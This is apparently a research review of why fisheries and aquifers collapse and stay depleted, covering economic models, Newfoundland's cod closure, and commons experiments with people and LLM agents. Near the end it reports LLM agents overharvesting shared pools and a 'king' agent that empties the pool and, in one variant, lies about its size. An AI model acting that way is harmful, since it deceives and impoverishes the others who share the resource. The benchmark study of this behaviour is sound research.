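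Jasechko's review cannot show how often such measures succeed, because Jasechko started with recoveries and then looked for their causes. The review would leave out places that built a canal and saw no improvement. Jasechko says the bad cases far outnumber the good ones.

A higher water level is also weaker evidence of recovery than it seems, at least in a confined aquifer, which lies sealed beneath clay. The pores there stay full even when the level in a well falls, so the level measures pressure more than the amount of water. The USGS values for the confined layers at Pixley imply that a 40 m fall below the previous low releases a layer of water about 2.3 m deep, while a 40 m rise restores only about 4 cm. The level can therefore return to its old height with about 2% of the water that left. The level may even recover quickly because so much of the pore space is gone.

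### How much usable storage is gone

Hasan et al. and Turco et al. both treat the volume by which the ground sank as the volume of lost storage. This correctly measures the lost space, but most of that space was in clay, and wells draw mainly on sand and gravel. Clay takes decades to drain and would take as long to refill, so people could never have used that space as they use a reservoir.

Smith, Knight and colleagues (2017) estimated the permanent loss of storage in the southern San Joaquin Valley between 2007 and 2010. NASA JPL's *Overpumping reduces California's groundwater storage* gives the loss as 336,000 to 606,000 acre-feet, or about 0.4 to 0.75 km³, and notes that Hetch Hetchy, the main reservoir for the San Francisco area, holds about 360,000 acre-feet. This comparison can mislead because Hetch Hetchy can fill and empty every year, while the lost space in the clay could have supplied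 its water only once in a lifetime.

The lost space is also small compared with the whole aquifer. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2019) reports estimates that the San Joaquin aquifer permanently shrank by 0.5–2% in the drought of 2007–09 and by 0.4–3.25% in that of 2012–15, or at most 5.25% in total. The valley lost about 30 km³ of groundwater in the second drought alone. Lees and Knight's figure for the volume lost to all the sinking from 2006 to 2022 is less than half of that, so the valley still has far more empty space than water to fill it.

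Some of its farmers already use that space. The Arvin-Edison Water Storage District, near Bakersfield, lets surplus river water soak into the ground in wet years and pumps it out in dry ones. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reports that Jasechko counts the district's aquifer among the 67 recoveries. The aquifer evidently can still store water for later pumping, despite nearly a century of compaction in the valley.

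The clay's one-time supply still mattered to the people who pumped it. In heavily overdrawn confined aquifers, permanently compacting clay typically supplies 10–30% of the well water, and in parts of the San Joaquin Valley it has supplied as much as 42%, according to the USGS. Because the clay can't supply that water again, users who let the level fall to the same low a second time will get 10–30% less water on the way down. If they keep pumping as much as before, they will reach the old low sooner and begin to compact clay that had not yet compacted. The loss is therefore greatest in a drought, when people most need the groundwater.

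Compaction may also make wells less productive and slow the flow of water to deeper layers. Larochelle and colleagues consider this likely in the Sacramento Valley but did not measure it.

The most expensive damage may be above ground. Canals rely on a gentle, even slope, which uneven sinking disrupts. Stanford University's *Groundwater pumping drives rapid sinking in California* (2024) reports that sinking has forced multimillion-dollar repairs to canals and aqueducts across the San Joaquin Valley. A sagging canal carries less water, leaving farmers less to use in place of groundwater or to put back into the aquifer. Since four-fifths of the recoveries that Jasechko found involved another source of water, a damaged canal could delay an aquifer's recovery more than the lost space in the clay does.

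## Economic and political forces that keep a collapse in place

Under open access, people keep fishing a shrinking stock until fishing no longer pays, and by then it can be too late for the stock to recover. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to the fact that the sea yields no rent, meaning income beyond the cost of fishing, because new boats compete it away.

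### When fishing stops paying

Boats break even when the stock is at c/(pq), where c is the cost of a day's fishing, p is the price of a tonne of fish and q is the share of the stock caught in a day. If a trawler costs $2,000 a day to run, catches 0.00001 of the stock each day and sells its fish for $1,000 a tonne, it breaks even when the stock is 200,000 tonnes. With gear 2.5 times as effective, it breaks even at 80,000 tonnes.

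In the opening model, a stock below 100,000 tonnes shrinks even without fishing. With the better gear, fishing is still profitable when the stock first falls below that level, so boats start to leave only after it can no longer recover.

Even a stock of 200,000 tonnes is at risk in that model. It grows 8% a year at that size, just enough to replace the catch from 8,000 vessel-days. If a poor year for young fish lowers the stock to 190,000 tonnes, growth drops to 7.3%. The same boats then catch more than growth replaces, and the stock keeps shrinking unless some boats leave quickly. A stock with logistic growth would grow by a higher percentage after the same setback and return to its old size.

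The break-even rule also assumes a constant price, but scarce goods often become expensive. In the model used by Taylor and Weder (2023), in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, consumers spend a fixed share of their income on the harvest, so the price doubles when the catch halves. Harvesters then take the same share of the stock every year, however small it gets, and there is no size at which they give up. The stock collapses if that share is above

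r(1 − v)²/(4v),

where v is the threshold as a share of the maximum size and r sets the overall pace of growth. The opening model corresponds to r = 0.1 and v = 0.1, which gives 20.25%, the limit found there. The price of northern cod probably never rose this steeply, since buyers could switch to cod from elsewhere or to other white fish.

A jump in price can do as much damage as better gear, as in Taylor and Weder's example of the American buffalo. Raw buffalo hides were practically worthless until 1871, when British tanners worked out how to turn them into strong leather. A crew of four could then take 1,500 hides a month, worth about $4,500, while a ranch or railroad job paid $50. Hunters killed almost all of the 10–15 million buffalo left on the Great Plains in just over ten years, and an expedition in 1888 found about 100.

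### One owner instead of many

A single owner of a fish stock benefits from the fish left in the water and so has a reason to limit the catch. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark pointed out that this reason may not be strong enough. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes his warning that a profit-seeking owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation".

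Clark's argument treats a fish stock as an investment that competes with others. Suppose a slow-growing stock has a maximum size of 1,000,000 tonnes and r = 0.05, and each tonne brings a profit of $500 however many fish are left. At 500,000 tonnes, the stock yields 12,500 tonnes a year, for a profit of $6.25 million. Catching all 500,000 tonnes at once brings in $250 million, which earns $20 million a year at 8% interest. In this simple case, wiping out the stock is more profitable whenever the interest rate is above r. Whales and other very slow breeders could meet that condition. For a cod stock with r = 0.2, the owner would have to expect a return of more than 20% a year elsewhere for wiping it out to be more profitable.

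In most fisheries, though, scarce fish cost more to catch. Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn based their reply, *Economics of Overexploitation Revisited* (2007), on this point. They studied two Pacific tuna stocks, Australian tiger prawns and orange roughy, a deep-sea fish that grows very slowly. In all four cases, the most profitable stock size was larger than BMSY, the size that gives the largest steady catch. At the most profitable size, boats needed 20–30% less effort than at BMSY for the same or a slightly smaller catch. They concluded that fishing becomes unprofitable long before the last fish is gone.

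A stock with a threshold can still die out even if fishing stops long before the last fish is caught. In the example above, the better-equipped trawlers stop with 80,000 tonnes left, and the stock dies out anyway. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that if a stock has a minimum viable size and starts out small enough, wiping it out is the most profitable choice at any interest rate.

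Clark also disputed how much the cost of fishing rises as fish become scarce. Suppose the catch is qEᵅBᵝ, where E is fishing effort, B is the size of the stock and q is a constant. For fish that gather in dense schools, β can be close to zero, because boats find the last schools almost as easily as the first. Clark showed that if α + β is 1 or less, some combination of price, cost and interest rate makes extinction profitable. In the model for one of the four fisheries, the estimates of α and β added up to exactly 1. Cod also gather in dense groups, so catches can stay good while the stock declines.

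### Boats with no other use

Suppose the trawler's cost of $2,000 a day consists of $800 for fuel and wages and $1,200 for the boat itself. Someone deciding whether to build a boat has to count the full $2,000. An owner who already has a boat and can't sell it or use it for anything else will keep fishing as long as the catch brings in $800 a day. Under open access, this lowers the break-even stock from 200,000 tonnes to 80,000, the same drop the better gear caused. Robert McKelvey showed in the 1980s that boats without other uses can push a stock well below the level the simple rule predicts.

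Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, asked how a single owner should rebuild an overfished stock when the boats cannot be sold. In earlier models, owners could sell unwanted boats at full price, and the best plan was to stop all fishing until the stock reached its target. If boats can only wear out, the owner should start fishing again before then, with every remaining boat, and let the stock grow as the fleet shrinks. The stock reaches the same size, but more slowly. A long closure is best only if the boats have other uses, although a brief one can make sense if the stock is severely depleted.

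The table shows the stock size at which fishing settles, calculated with their formulas for this trawler and a logistic stock with a maximum size of 1,000,000 tonnes and r = 0.2. For a single owner, the values in the last column are temporary, because boats eventually need replacing.

| Who controls the fishing | Counting the cost of boats (tonnes) | Boats already bought (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, 5% interest | 523,000 | 438,000 |
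| One owner, 25% interest | 341,000 | 185,000 |
| Open access | 200,000 | 80,000 |

Open access does more damage here than idle boats do. A patient owner would keep the stock near its BMSY of 500,000 tonnes, even with boats already paid for. The stock falls below 100,000 tonnes when open access is combined with boats that cannot leave the fishery.

The advice to rebuild gradually depends on Clark and colleagues' assumption that an unfished stock grows at every size, which may be false for some stocks. If a stock has a threshold size below which it doesn't grow, fishing with the whole old fleet could push it below that size. Northern cod were so depleted by 1995 that even by Clark and colleagues' reasoning a closure was probably right, though not necessarily a long one.

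### Good years, bad years and subsidies

Politics makes it harder still to shrink a fleet. *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, 1993) describes a ratchet in fisheries whose stocks fluctuate. A run of good years encourages people to buy boats and build processing plants, and nothing restrains this investment. When stocks return to normal, there is strong pressure not to cut back because jobs and investments are at stake, so the industry asks the government for help. The government pays a subsidy that is supposed to be temporary, and the extra boats keep fishing.

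Uncertainty about fish stocks helps those who want to keep fishing. Ludwig and colleagues recount that California's state scientists recommended a yearly limit on sardine catches early in the fishery's history. The industry opposed it and found other scientists willing to say that overfishing such a species was virtually impossible. The sardines later collapsed, and researchers were still arguing about the cause decades afterward. Settling such arguments would take experiments with lower catches, which would cost the industry money immediately and might bring no benefit later.

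Newfoundland fits the ratchet fairly well. The Canadian fleet expanded while the cod were increasing after 1977, and ministers later cut the quota more slowly than scientists advised. By then too many people depended on cod and other groundfish (species that live near the seabed). According to testimony to the House of Commons of Canada about the Auditor General's findings, even a return to the stock levels of the 1980s would not give all of them an adequate income.

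A government can try to shrink a fishing fleet by buying boats or licences from people who agree to leave the fishery. This works best when owners don't expect it, because the prospect of a buyout makes investment less risky and so acts as a subsidy for building boats.

### Newfoundland after the closure

When Canada closed the northern cod fishery in 1992, most people expected it to reopen in 1994, according to a report by the Canadian House of Commons fisheries committee. The first support program ran out in May 1994. By then almost all the other groundfish stocks in Atlantic Canada were in crisis too, and the government started a larger program, The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS). It had a budget of $1.9 billion for about 30,000 fishers and plant workers in five provinces, or roughly $63,000 each.

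Human Resources Development Canada's *The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS)* describes a program meant to support incomes, move people into other work, reduce fishing capacity and develop local economies. These aims conflicted, because income support gave people a reason to wait for the cod to return instead of leaving the fishery. More people qualified than the government had expected, but the budget stayed the same, which put pressure on retraining funds. Officials had to arrange training for thousands of people at once and relied largely on existing job programs.

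About 15,000 people no longer depended fully on TAGS when one of its defenders testified to Canada's House of Commons. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have found other work anyway.

TAGS did little to shrink the fleet, retiring only 545 groundfish licences while 10,435 core licence holders remained. *Rationalization and Renewal*, a 1997 chapter by Canada's Auditor General, reports that the fisheries minister had also frozen 5,346 inactive licences in 1992. After appeals and a review, the government eliminated 1,981 of them. Cancelling an inactive licence saves no fish at the time, but it reduces the number of boats that can return when the stock recovers.

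Many people left Newfoundland and Labrador instead. The province's census population fell almost 10%, from about 568,000 in 1991 to 513,000 in 2001, though not everyone who left did so because of the cod. Dwan Street, the fishers' union president, told Forward that friends and relatives had moved to Alberta and Toronto and that her home town, Port Union, "just never recovered". Barry Darby, a retired teacher and fisherman, said that employment insurance supported people without work. Men in fishing towns used their free summers to paint their houses and mow their lawns.

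Crab and shrimp replaced the lost income from cod, and by the late 1990s the province's total catch was worth more than it had been before the closure. In 2025 snow crab brought in $708 million, compared with $62 million for northern cod. The money did not reach everyone who had lost work, because shellfish plants needed fewer people, as in Port Union.

### Whether these interests held back the cod

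Pressure to resume fishing slowed the recovery, probably by a few years. Without the inshore fishing of 1999–2002, the spawning stock in 2003 might have been about 43,000 tonnes instead of 23,000. The stock later grew by 27% a year, and at that rate it would take two to three years to close the gap. The much lighter fishing from 2004 until the stock left the critical zone in 2016 delayed the recovery by at most about another two to three years.

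That makes perhaps five years out of the 24 between the closure and 2016. The figure could be higher, because this calculation leaves out the young that the caught fish would have produced, or lower, if some of those fish would have starved. In the southern Gulf, the reopenings probably did more harm, because the stock there was barely growing.

The effect of income support is harder to judge. It kept people in fishing towns, where they had good reason to press for a reopening. But without it, 30,000 people would have had no income and would have pressed much harder, and the government might have given in sooner. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn recommend compensating fishers during rebuilding for this reason, funded by the higher profits that come later. In Canada, taxpayers paid for the support, and it took more than 30 years for the higher profits to come.

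The crab and shrimp fisheries probably helped the cod on balance. In Clark and colleagues' terms, they gave some boats another use, which makes a long closure much cheaper. They could also have created a group that preferred the cod to stay scarce, since cod eat shrimp and small crabs. The fishers Forward interviewed do not seem to think that way. Stephen Ryan has fished mainly for snow crab throughout his career, but he has fitted his 64-foot boat with an automatic line system for cod. Researchers expect the crab to move north as the water warms.

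Ryan's investment makes sense for him, but investments like it are how a ratchet starts. Fishers are buying equipment after two or three good years, and the cod's prospects depend on capelin, whose abundance scientists cannot predict even a year ahead. If the capelin decline again, the government will have to cut the quota for people who have just borrowed money to catch cod.

### Why farmers keep pumping

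Pumping groundwater is profitable as long as lifting the water costs less than the water is worth. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and a pump that is 60% efficient, raising a cubic metre of water by one metre costs about 0.045 cents. If that cubic metre is worth 10 cents to a farmer, pumping is profitable to a depth of about 220 m. At a quarter of that electricity price, the limit is 880 m. Several Indian states give farmers free electricity or charge a flat fee, so an extra hour of pumping costs them nothing and their only limit is how deep their wells reach.

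Like a trawler that has no other use, a well can stay in use after it would no longer be worth drilling. Suppose drilling and equipment add 6 cents to the cost of each cubic metre over the well's life. A farmer without a well would drill one only if the water were less than about 88 m down, but a farmer who already had one would keep pumping until the water was 220 m down. Orchards add to the pressure to keep pumping, because an almond grower who stops watering loses the trees, while a wheat farmer can leave a field empty in a dry year.

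Water law can discourage saving water too. In much of the western United States, people can lose a water right if they leave it unused for long enough. Kansas set the limit at five years in a row, but in 2012 legislators dropped the rule for groundwater in areas closed to new rights. A farmer could satisfy such a rule by pumping one year in five, so it probably does little to raise pumping in an ordinary year. It matters more to someone who wants to stop pumping for a decade, or for good, but keep the right to resume.

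Even subsidies for saving water can increase pumping. In western Kansas, government programs helped farmers pay for sprinklers that hang close to the crop and lose less water to wind and evaporation. In a 2014 paper, Lisa Pfeiffer and C.-Y. Cynthia Lin found that farmers who switched to these sprinklers pumped more groundwater, partly because they moved to crops that need more water. Kansas requires well owners to report how much they pump, so its records are better than those in most places.

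As with fishing gear, more efficient irrigation can encourage overuse by lowering costs. If a farmer pumps 500,000 cubic metres a year and new sprinklers raise the share that reaches the crop from 75% to 95%, the crop gets 475,000 cubic metres instead of 375,000. Each useful cubic metre then costs about a fifth less, which makes corn more attractive relative to crops that need less water. The aquifer can lose more water even if pumping stays the same, because some of the water that missed the crop used to soak back into the ground. Efficient sprinklers save groundwater only when combined with a limit on pumping.

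### Whether managing groundwater is worth it

Micha Gisser and David Sánchez argued in 1980 that limits on pumping may bring little benefit. They used data from the Pecos basin in New Mexico to compare unrestricted pumping with the best possible plan, and found that the plan made users only negligibly better off. They concluded that this should hold for any aquifer that is large compared with what people take from it.

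Suppose 100 farmers each pump 1 million cubic metres of water a year from an aquifer that lies under 1,000 km² of farmland and whose drainable pores make up 15% of its volume. If one farmer skips a year, the water table stays 6.7 mm higher. That saves the group about $300 a year in electricity, but the farmer who skipped gets only $3 of it. Farmers pump too much because the other $297 goes to their neighbours. But even the full $300 a year, forever, is worth only $6,000 at 5% interest, or 0.6 cents for each cubic metre left in the ground. If each cubic metre is worth 10 cents to the farmer who pumps it, the group as a whole loses money by leaving it there.

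Gisser and Sánchez counted the rising cost of lifting water but left out thresholds and lasting damage, and other economists replied that the result depends on these omissions. Suppose that in the made-up aquifer, one more metre of decline would make the clay compact and cause $30 million of damage to canals, wells and buildings. That metre contains 150 million cubic metres of water, so pumping each cubic metre would cause 20 cents of damage, more than 30 times the saving in electricity. Pumping the water would cost the group more than it is worth, but each farmer would still make a profit.

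In 2004, Phoebe Koundouri also used an aquifer in Cyprus to show that management can bring large gains when a small aquifer is close to running out. Gisser and Sánchez's conclusion is therefore reasonable for a large, sandy aquifer far from the sea, but it should not apply to the San Joaquin Valley or to a coast where seawater is moving in.

Knowing about lasting damage does not always stop people from causing it. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of irrigation in dry regions, which leaves salt in the soil. In ancient Sumer, in what is now Iraq, farmers had to switch from wheat to barley, which tolerates salt better. The soil scientist E. W. Hilgard warned in 1899 that irrigation would do the same in California, and farmers went ahead anyway.

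### Stopping the harm and repairing the damage

Open access, boats that owners can't sell, subsidies, cheap electricity and use-it-or-lose-it rules all keep people fishing and pumping. If a government removes these incentives in time, the fishery or aquifer can recover on its own, as long as the fish stock is above its threshold or the sand still has room for water. In the San Joaquin Valley, where farmers are still pumping heavily, these incentives are the main problem.

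The southern Gulf cod face a different obstacle, because there is almost no fishing left to discourage. The stock would need many more cod or far fewer seals, and somebody would have to pay for either. Seal hunting has little commercial future because the United States and the European Union ban most seal products. No private company would breed and release cod that any licensed boat could later catch, so open access can block a recovery as well as cause a collapse. Users do invest in a resource when they control who can withdraw it later, as the Arvin-Edison district in California does by storing river water underground.

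Slow recovery also weakens the case for paying to rebuild a fishery. Suppose a rebuilt fishery would earn $100 million a year. At 5% interest, those earnings are worth about $1.5 billion today if the fishery can open in six years, but only $620 million if it takes 24. At 10%, the values are about $560 million and $100 million. For the same reason, the planner in To's model does not rebuild a badly depleted stock.

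Some governments have waited anyway. Norway banned fishing for its spring-spawning herring for about 20 years after the stock collapsed around 1970. Per Sandberg of the Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries later compared the lost catches with what the recovered stock earned and concluded that the ban had been a good investment. However, the herring stock could still grow, and Norway controlled the waters where the survivors lived. If a stock keeps shrinking after fishing stops, a longer ban only adds to the cost.

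## Experiments in which people and AI agents share a resource that can collapse

Researchers can't rerun a real collapse such as that of the northern cod, so they give groups of people an imaginary stock, pay them for what they harvest and see whether they deplete it. They have also run similar experiments with AI agents. People tend to limit their harvest when they know the threshold for collapse, and do so much less when they don't. AI agents often deplete the resource, but in many of the experiments with them, it would have grown back if they had stopped harvesting.

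### When people know where the threshold is

In an experiment at Stockholm University, 150 people played in groups of three or four. Each group shared a stock of 50 units, and players earned 5 Swedish kronor, or about €0.55, for every unit they harvested. In each round, the players wrote down how much they were taking, and then the stock grew by up to 9 units. They could talk at any time, but they couldn't see what the others wrote and didn't know when the game would end.

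For 21 of the groups, growth changed gradually with the size of the stock. For the other 20, growth dropped from 7 units a round to 1 when the stock fell below 20, and did not return to normal until the stock was back at 25. A group that let the stock fall to 19 would have needed about six rounds without harvesting to restore normal growth, in a game of roughly 14 rounds.

The threshold made the stock less productive, but only 20% of the groups that faced it overharvested, compared with 57% of the other groups. Members of the groups with the threshold also earned more, an average of 177 kronor compared with 147.

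Among groups that shared their earnings equally, a sign of cooperation, those with a threshold were 85% efficient and those without were 68% efficient. This is surprising because a well-managed stock stays far above 20 units, so the threshold should make no difference to groups that cooperate. The researchers think people talked more and reached firmer agreements because of the danger. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the result itself. It comes from ratings that players gave after the game, available for only 30 of the 41 groups, and people who had just earned more may have remembered their discussions more fondly. The groups with a threshold still made mistakes, mostly by harvesting too little.

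### When the threshold is uncertain

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know how much restraint is enough. The players were 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. Each group of ten decided once how many chips to buy to prevent a disaster, rather than harvesting a shared stock. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, everyone lost about €15.

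In half of the 40 groups, the players knew they needed 150 chips. Eighteen of those 20 groups avoided the disaster, including all ten that knew the threshold but not exactly how much the disaster would cost. The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, and none avoided the disaster. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance. The other four bought no more than 120, and the randomly drawn threshold was higher than their total each time.

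The incentives explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, a fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If everyone else buys 15, a player who buys fewer loses €15 to save at most €6. With an uncertain threshold, each chip beyond the first 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the €0.05 that every player receives per chip, but pays €1. The ten players together gain €2 from each chip, so the group should keep buying up to 200 chips, but each player does better by stopping.

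Letting the players make nonbinding pledges before buying did not solve this problem. In groups with an uncertain threshold and a known €15 loss, players pledged about 16 chips each and then bought about 8.

A little uncertainty about where the threshold lies may be harmless. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg calculated how wide the range of possible thresholds could be before cooperation should fail, and behaviour changed sharply around that width. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* concludes from later experiments that people may also do better with an uncertain threshold than with none, although cooperation usually collapses when they don't know where the threshold is.

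Fishers in Colombia seemed to cope better with uncertainty. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) adapted the Stockholm game for 256 fishers in four Caribbean communities. The fishers played in groups of four, could talk to each other, and earned about $0.14 for each fish they caught. After six ordinary rounds, the researchers reset the stock to 50 fish and ran ten more rounds. In three of the four versions of the game, a "climate event" could then slow the growth of small stocks for the rest of the game. After the event, a stock of 5 to 27 fish grew by only one fish a round, instead of 5 or 10. A group with 20 fish left could normally get back to 30 by not fishing for one round, but after the event it would have to stop fishing for eight rounds to reach 28, where normal growth resumed.

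In one version the event was certain, in another it had a 50% chance in each round, and in a third the chance was somewhere between 10% and 90%. Fishers took fewer fish in all three than in the version without an event, and the reduction was largest with the 50% chance. They also kept cooperating, as measured by comparing each catch with a fair share of the fish above the threshold. Each version had only 16 groups, so the differences between versions could be partly due to chance.

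Rocha and colleagues conclude that telling people about uncertainty matters more for policy than estimating precisely where tipping points lie. Their experiment does not test whether precise estimates matter less, because the threshold was 28 fish in every version where the event could happen. Only the event was uncertain, and with a 50% chance each round, it was 97% likely to happen within five rounds. When players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment did not know how much they needed to contribute, their cooperation collapsed.

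In *Sustaining local commons in the face of uncertain ecological thresholds*, Schill and Rocha (2023) also found that the effects of the thresholds depended heavily on the people playing. Unequal catches and differences between communities seemed to limit or even remove those effects.

Managers of real stocks usually face both kinds of uncertainty. For example, scientists are unsure where the Allee threshold lies for cod off southern Newfoundland, or whether the stock has one. The fishery is therefore closer to Barrett and Dannenberg's harder game than to the one in Stockholm.

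### GovSim and its forgiving lake

Most commons experiments with large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, build on GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In its best-known version, five LLM agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches at the same time and then discuss the results in ordinary language. The remaining stock doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. A run lasts up to 12 months but ends early if the stock falls below 5 tonnes.

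The table shows what happens if every agent takes the same catch each month.

| Monthly catch per agent (tonnes) | Left after month 1 | Left after month 2 | Left after month 3 | Left after month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10.5 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| 11 | 45 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| 12 | 40 | 20 | 0 | – |

The fishery can last forever if the agents catch 10 tonnes each, but if they catch 12 tonnes each, they empty the lake in month three. Small excesses grow quickly because catching a fish this month also removes the fish it would have added by next month.

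Most of the 2024 models failed this test. Across this game and two similar ones about a pasture and a polluted river, even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of its runs. Groups overused the resource more when they could not talk. They did better when Piatti and colleagues prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

These failures show a lack of restraint but provide little evidence about persistent collapse. If the agents taking 12 tonnes each stopped fishing after month two, the 20 tonnes left would grow to 40, then 80, then 100, refilling the lake after three doublings. Northern cod needed about three years to double once during their fastest recovery. If fish in the lake did not reproduce when less than 25 tonnes were left, they would not recover even if the agents stopped fishing at 20 tonnes. Even agents taking 10.5 tonnes each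 would leave less than 25 tonnes in month four.

The fish stock in GovSim's lake can recover even if the agents don't stop fishing completely. When 20 tonnes are left, the lake holds 40 tonnes the next month, so the agents can take 4 tonnes each indefinitely without reducing the stock further. If they take 3 tonnes each, the stock starts to recover.

### Changing the prompt or the rules

Later experiments with GovSim show that its results depend on how researchers set up the agents. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B that their relations with one another were good or bad. In games with three agents, good relations led to clearly better outcomes than bad ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. The benefit of good relations was less consistent when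 compared with saying nothing about relations. In games with five agents, GPT-4.1's results hardly changed, Llama's often improved, and those of the other two models sometimes got worse.

Another prompt helped agents that could not talk to each other. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents were prompted to work out a division of labour from their roles and the task instead of trying to predict one another, which raised the total gain in GovSim from 207 to 400. Identical agents that try to predict each other tend to make the same prediction and respond in the same way, so they can all go after the same fish.

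In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents change the rules they lived under by writing laws as short computer programs and voting on them. Each of the five agents needed seven units of fish a round, and an agent that could not meet this need from its catch or savings dropped out. Rehm tested eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Large 3.

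When the lake could always hold 100 units, 75% of communities that could make laws lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 52.5% of communities without laws. The difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.21), so it may be partly or wholly due to chance.

Rehm then made the lake's capacity shrink on a fixed schedule. When capacity fell to 56 units, the lake could sustain a catch of at most 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. None of the communities without laws kept every agent from starving, and only 2.5% of those with laws did.

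The agents often proposed expelling a member, which would have cut demand to 28, but rarely voted for it. In a separate test of a law taken from one of the runs, agents approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent it would remove, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis.

Communities did better with savings than with voting alone. When they began with 100 units of fish in a shared treasury, 11 of 40 succeeded, and 10 of those 11 kept all five members. The treasury could cover one agent's needs for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted.

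The lake in Rehm's experiment shrinks no matter how the agents fish, so the experiment tests how they adapt to worse conditions, as cod fishers had to when capelin disappeared. It does not test whether agents would avoid causing lasting damage.

### Hundreds of agents

Many real commons have far more than five users. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. Asking a model for every decision would cost too much at that scale, so each model wrote strategies in words and then turned each one into a program that made the decisions. For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies meant to help the group and 512 meant to help the individual.

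One of the three games was a commons that lasted 20 rounds. A restrained player takes half of an equal share of the stock, and an intensive player takes a full share. Let s be the stock as a share of its maximum, and x the share of players who show restraint. After the harvest, xs/2 is left, and the next round's stock is

(xs/2)(3 − xs).

If all users show restraint, a full stock stays full. If 80% do, it settles at about 63% of its maximum, and if 70% do, at about 20%. If two-thirds of users or fewer show restraint, the stock declines toward zero. A fairly small rise in intensive users can therefore ruin the resource even while most users are still restrained.

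But this stock has no Allee threshold. However small it is, it grows by nearly 50% a round once every player shows restraint. The only level from which it can't recover is zero, which the group reaches if every player harvests intensively in the same round.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could switch to another model or instruction and tended to copy users with higher payoffs. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low. This may be because one player's restraint preserves less of the stock in a larger group. A player who gives up half of their possible catch leaves an extra eighth of the stock in place in a group of four, but less than 1% in a group of 64. Copying successful users then spreads intensive harvesting, so the result depends on how users choose their agents as well as on how the models behave.

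### One agent with more power

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) built a game called SovSim in which one agent can have more power than the other three. The four share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and the money they leave doubles each round, up to $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool drops to zero permanently.

That rule creates a true threshold at 10% of the maximum. A pool of $6 would otherwise be full again after five rounds, but under the rule it is permanently lost.

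Borah tested eleven models. The table gives results for six of them, first with four equal agents and then with a "king" who moves last and can take everything the others leave.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, equal agents | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, with a king | Average rounds survived, with a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 12.0 |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 3.8 |
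| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 0% | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

Results were slightly worse overall when the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. A "boss", who moved last but could take no more than $30 a round, did less damage. Across all eleven models, the pool usually failed sooner when the powerful agent took a larger share of what the others had left.

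Kings that emptied the pool also hurt themselves. Each agent earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of whatever the whole group leaves. If the others leave $60, a king earns $20 by taking it all, or $15 by taking nothing, which leaves a full pool for the next round. A king that empties the pool therefore gains $5 at once but loses its earnings from every later round. With GPT-4o-mini, the four agents together earned $42 in the game with a king and $1,032 in the game without one.

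The good results among equal agents are less impressive than they look, because an agent in this game gains little by taking more. Taking another $3 earns an agent $1 but lowers its share of the remaining pool by $0.75, for a net gain of only $0.25. In most fisheries, a crew that leaves a fish in the water gives up nearly all of the fish's value. Borah also ran each game only five times per model, with settings that made the models' answers as predictable as possible, so the five runs are not very independent.

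### An energy store that wears out

The experiment closest to a test of lasting damage is in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Four agents represent households that produce some of their own power and share an energy store. Its capacity is initially 60 kWh, and it starts half full. A renewable source refills it along a logistic curve, fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty.

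Heavy use reduces the store's capacity, and draining it below 30% of its capacity adds to the loss. This resembles the compaction of an aquifer, except that the store can slowly regain capacity. If the agents left a well-filled store alone, it would regain half of the lost capacity in about 11 rounds of a 24-round run.

The researchers told each agent to keep its own power on. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had done. The researchers warned them that drawing heavily on the store, or leaving it below its "safe floor", would lower its future capacity for everyone, but did not tell them where the floor was. Some of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups also knew there was a danger but not exactly where it began.

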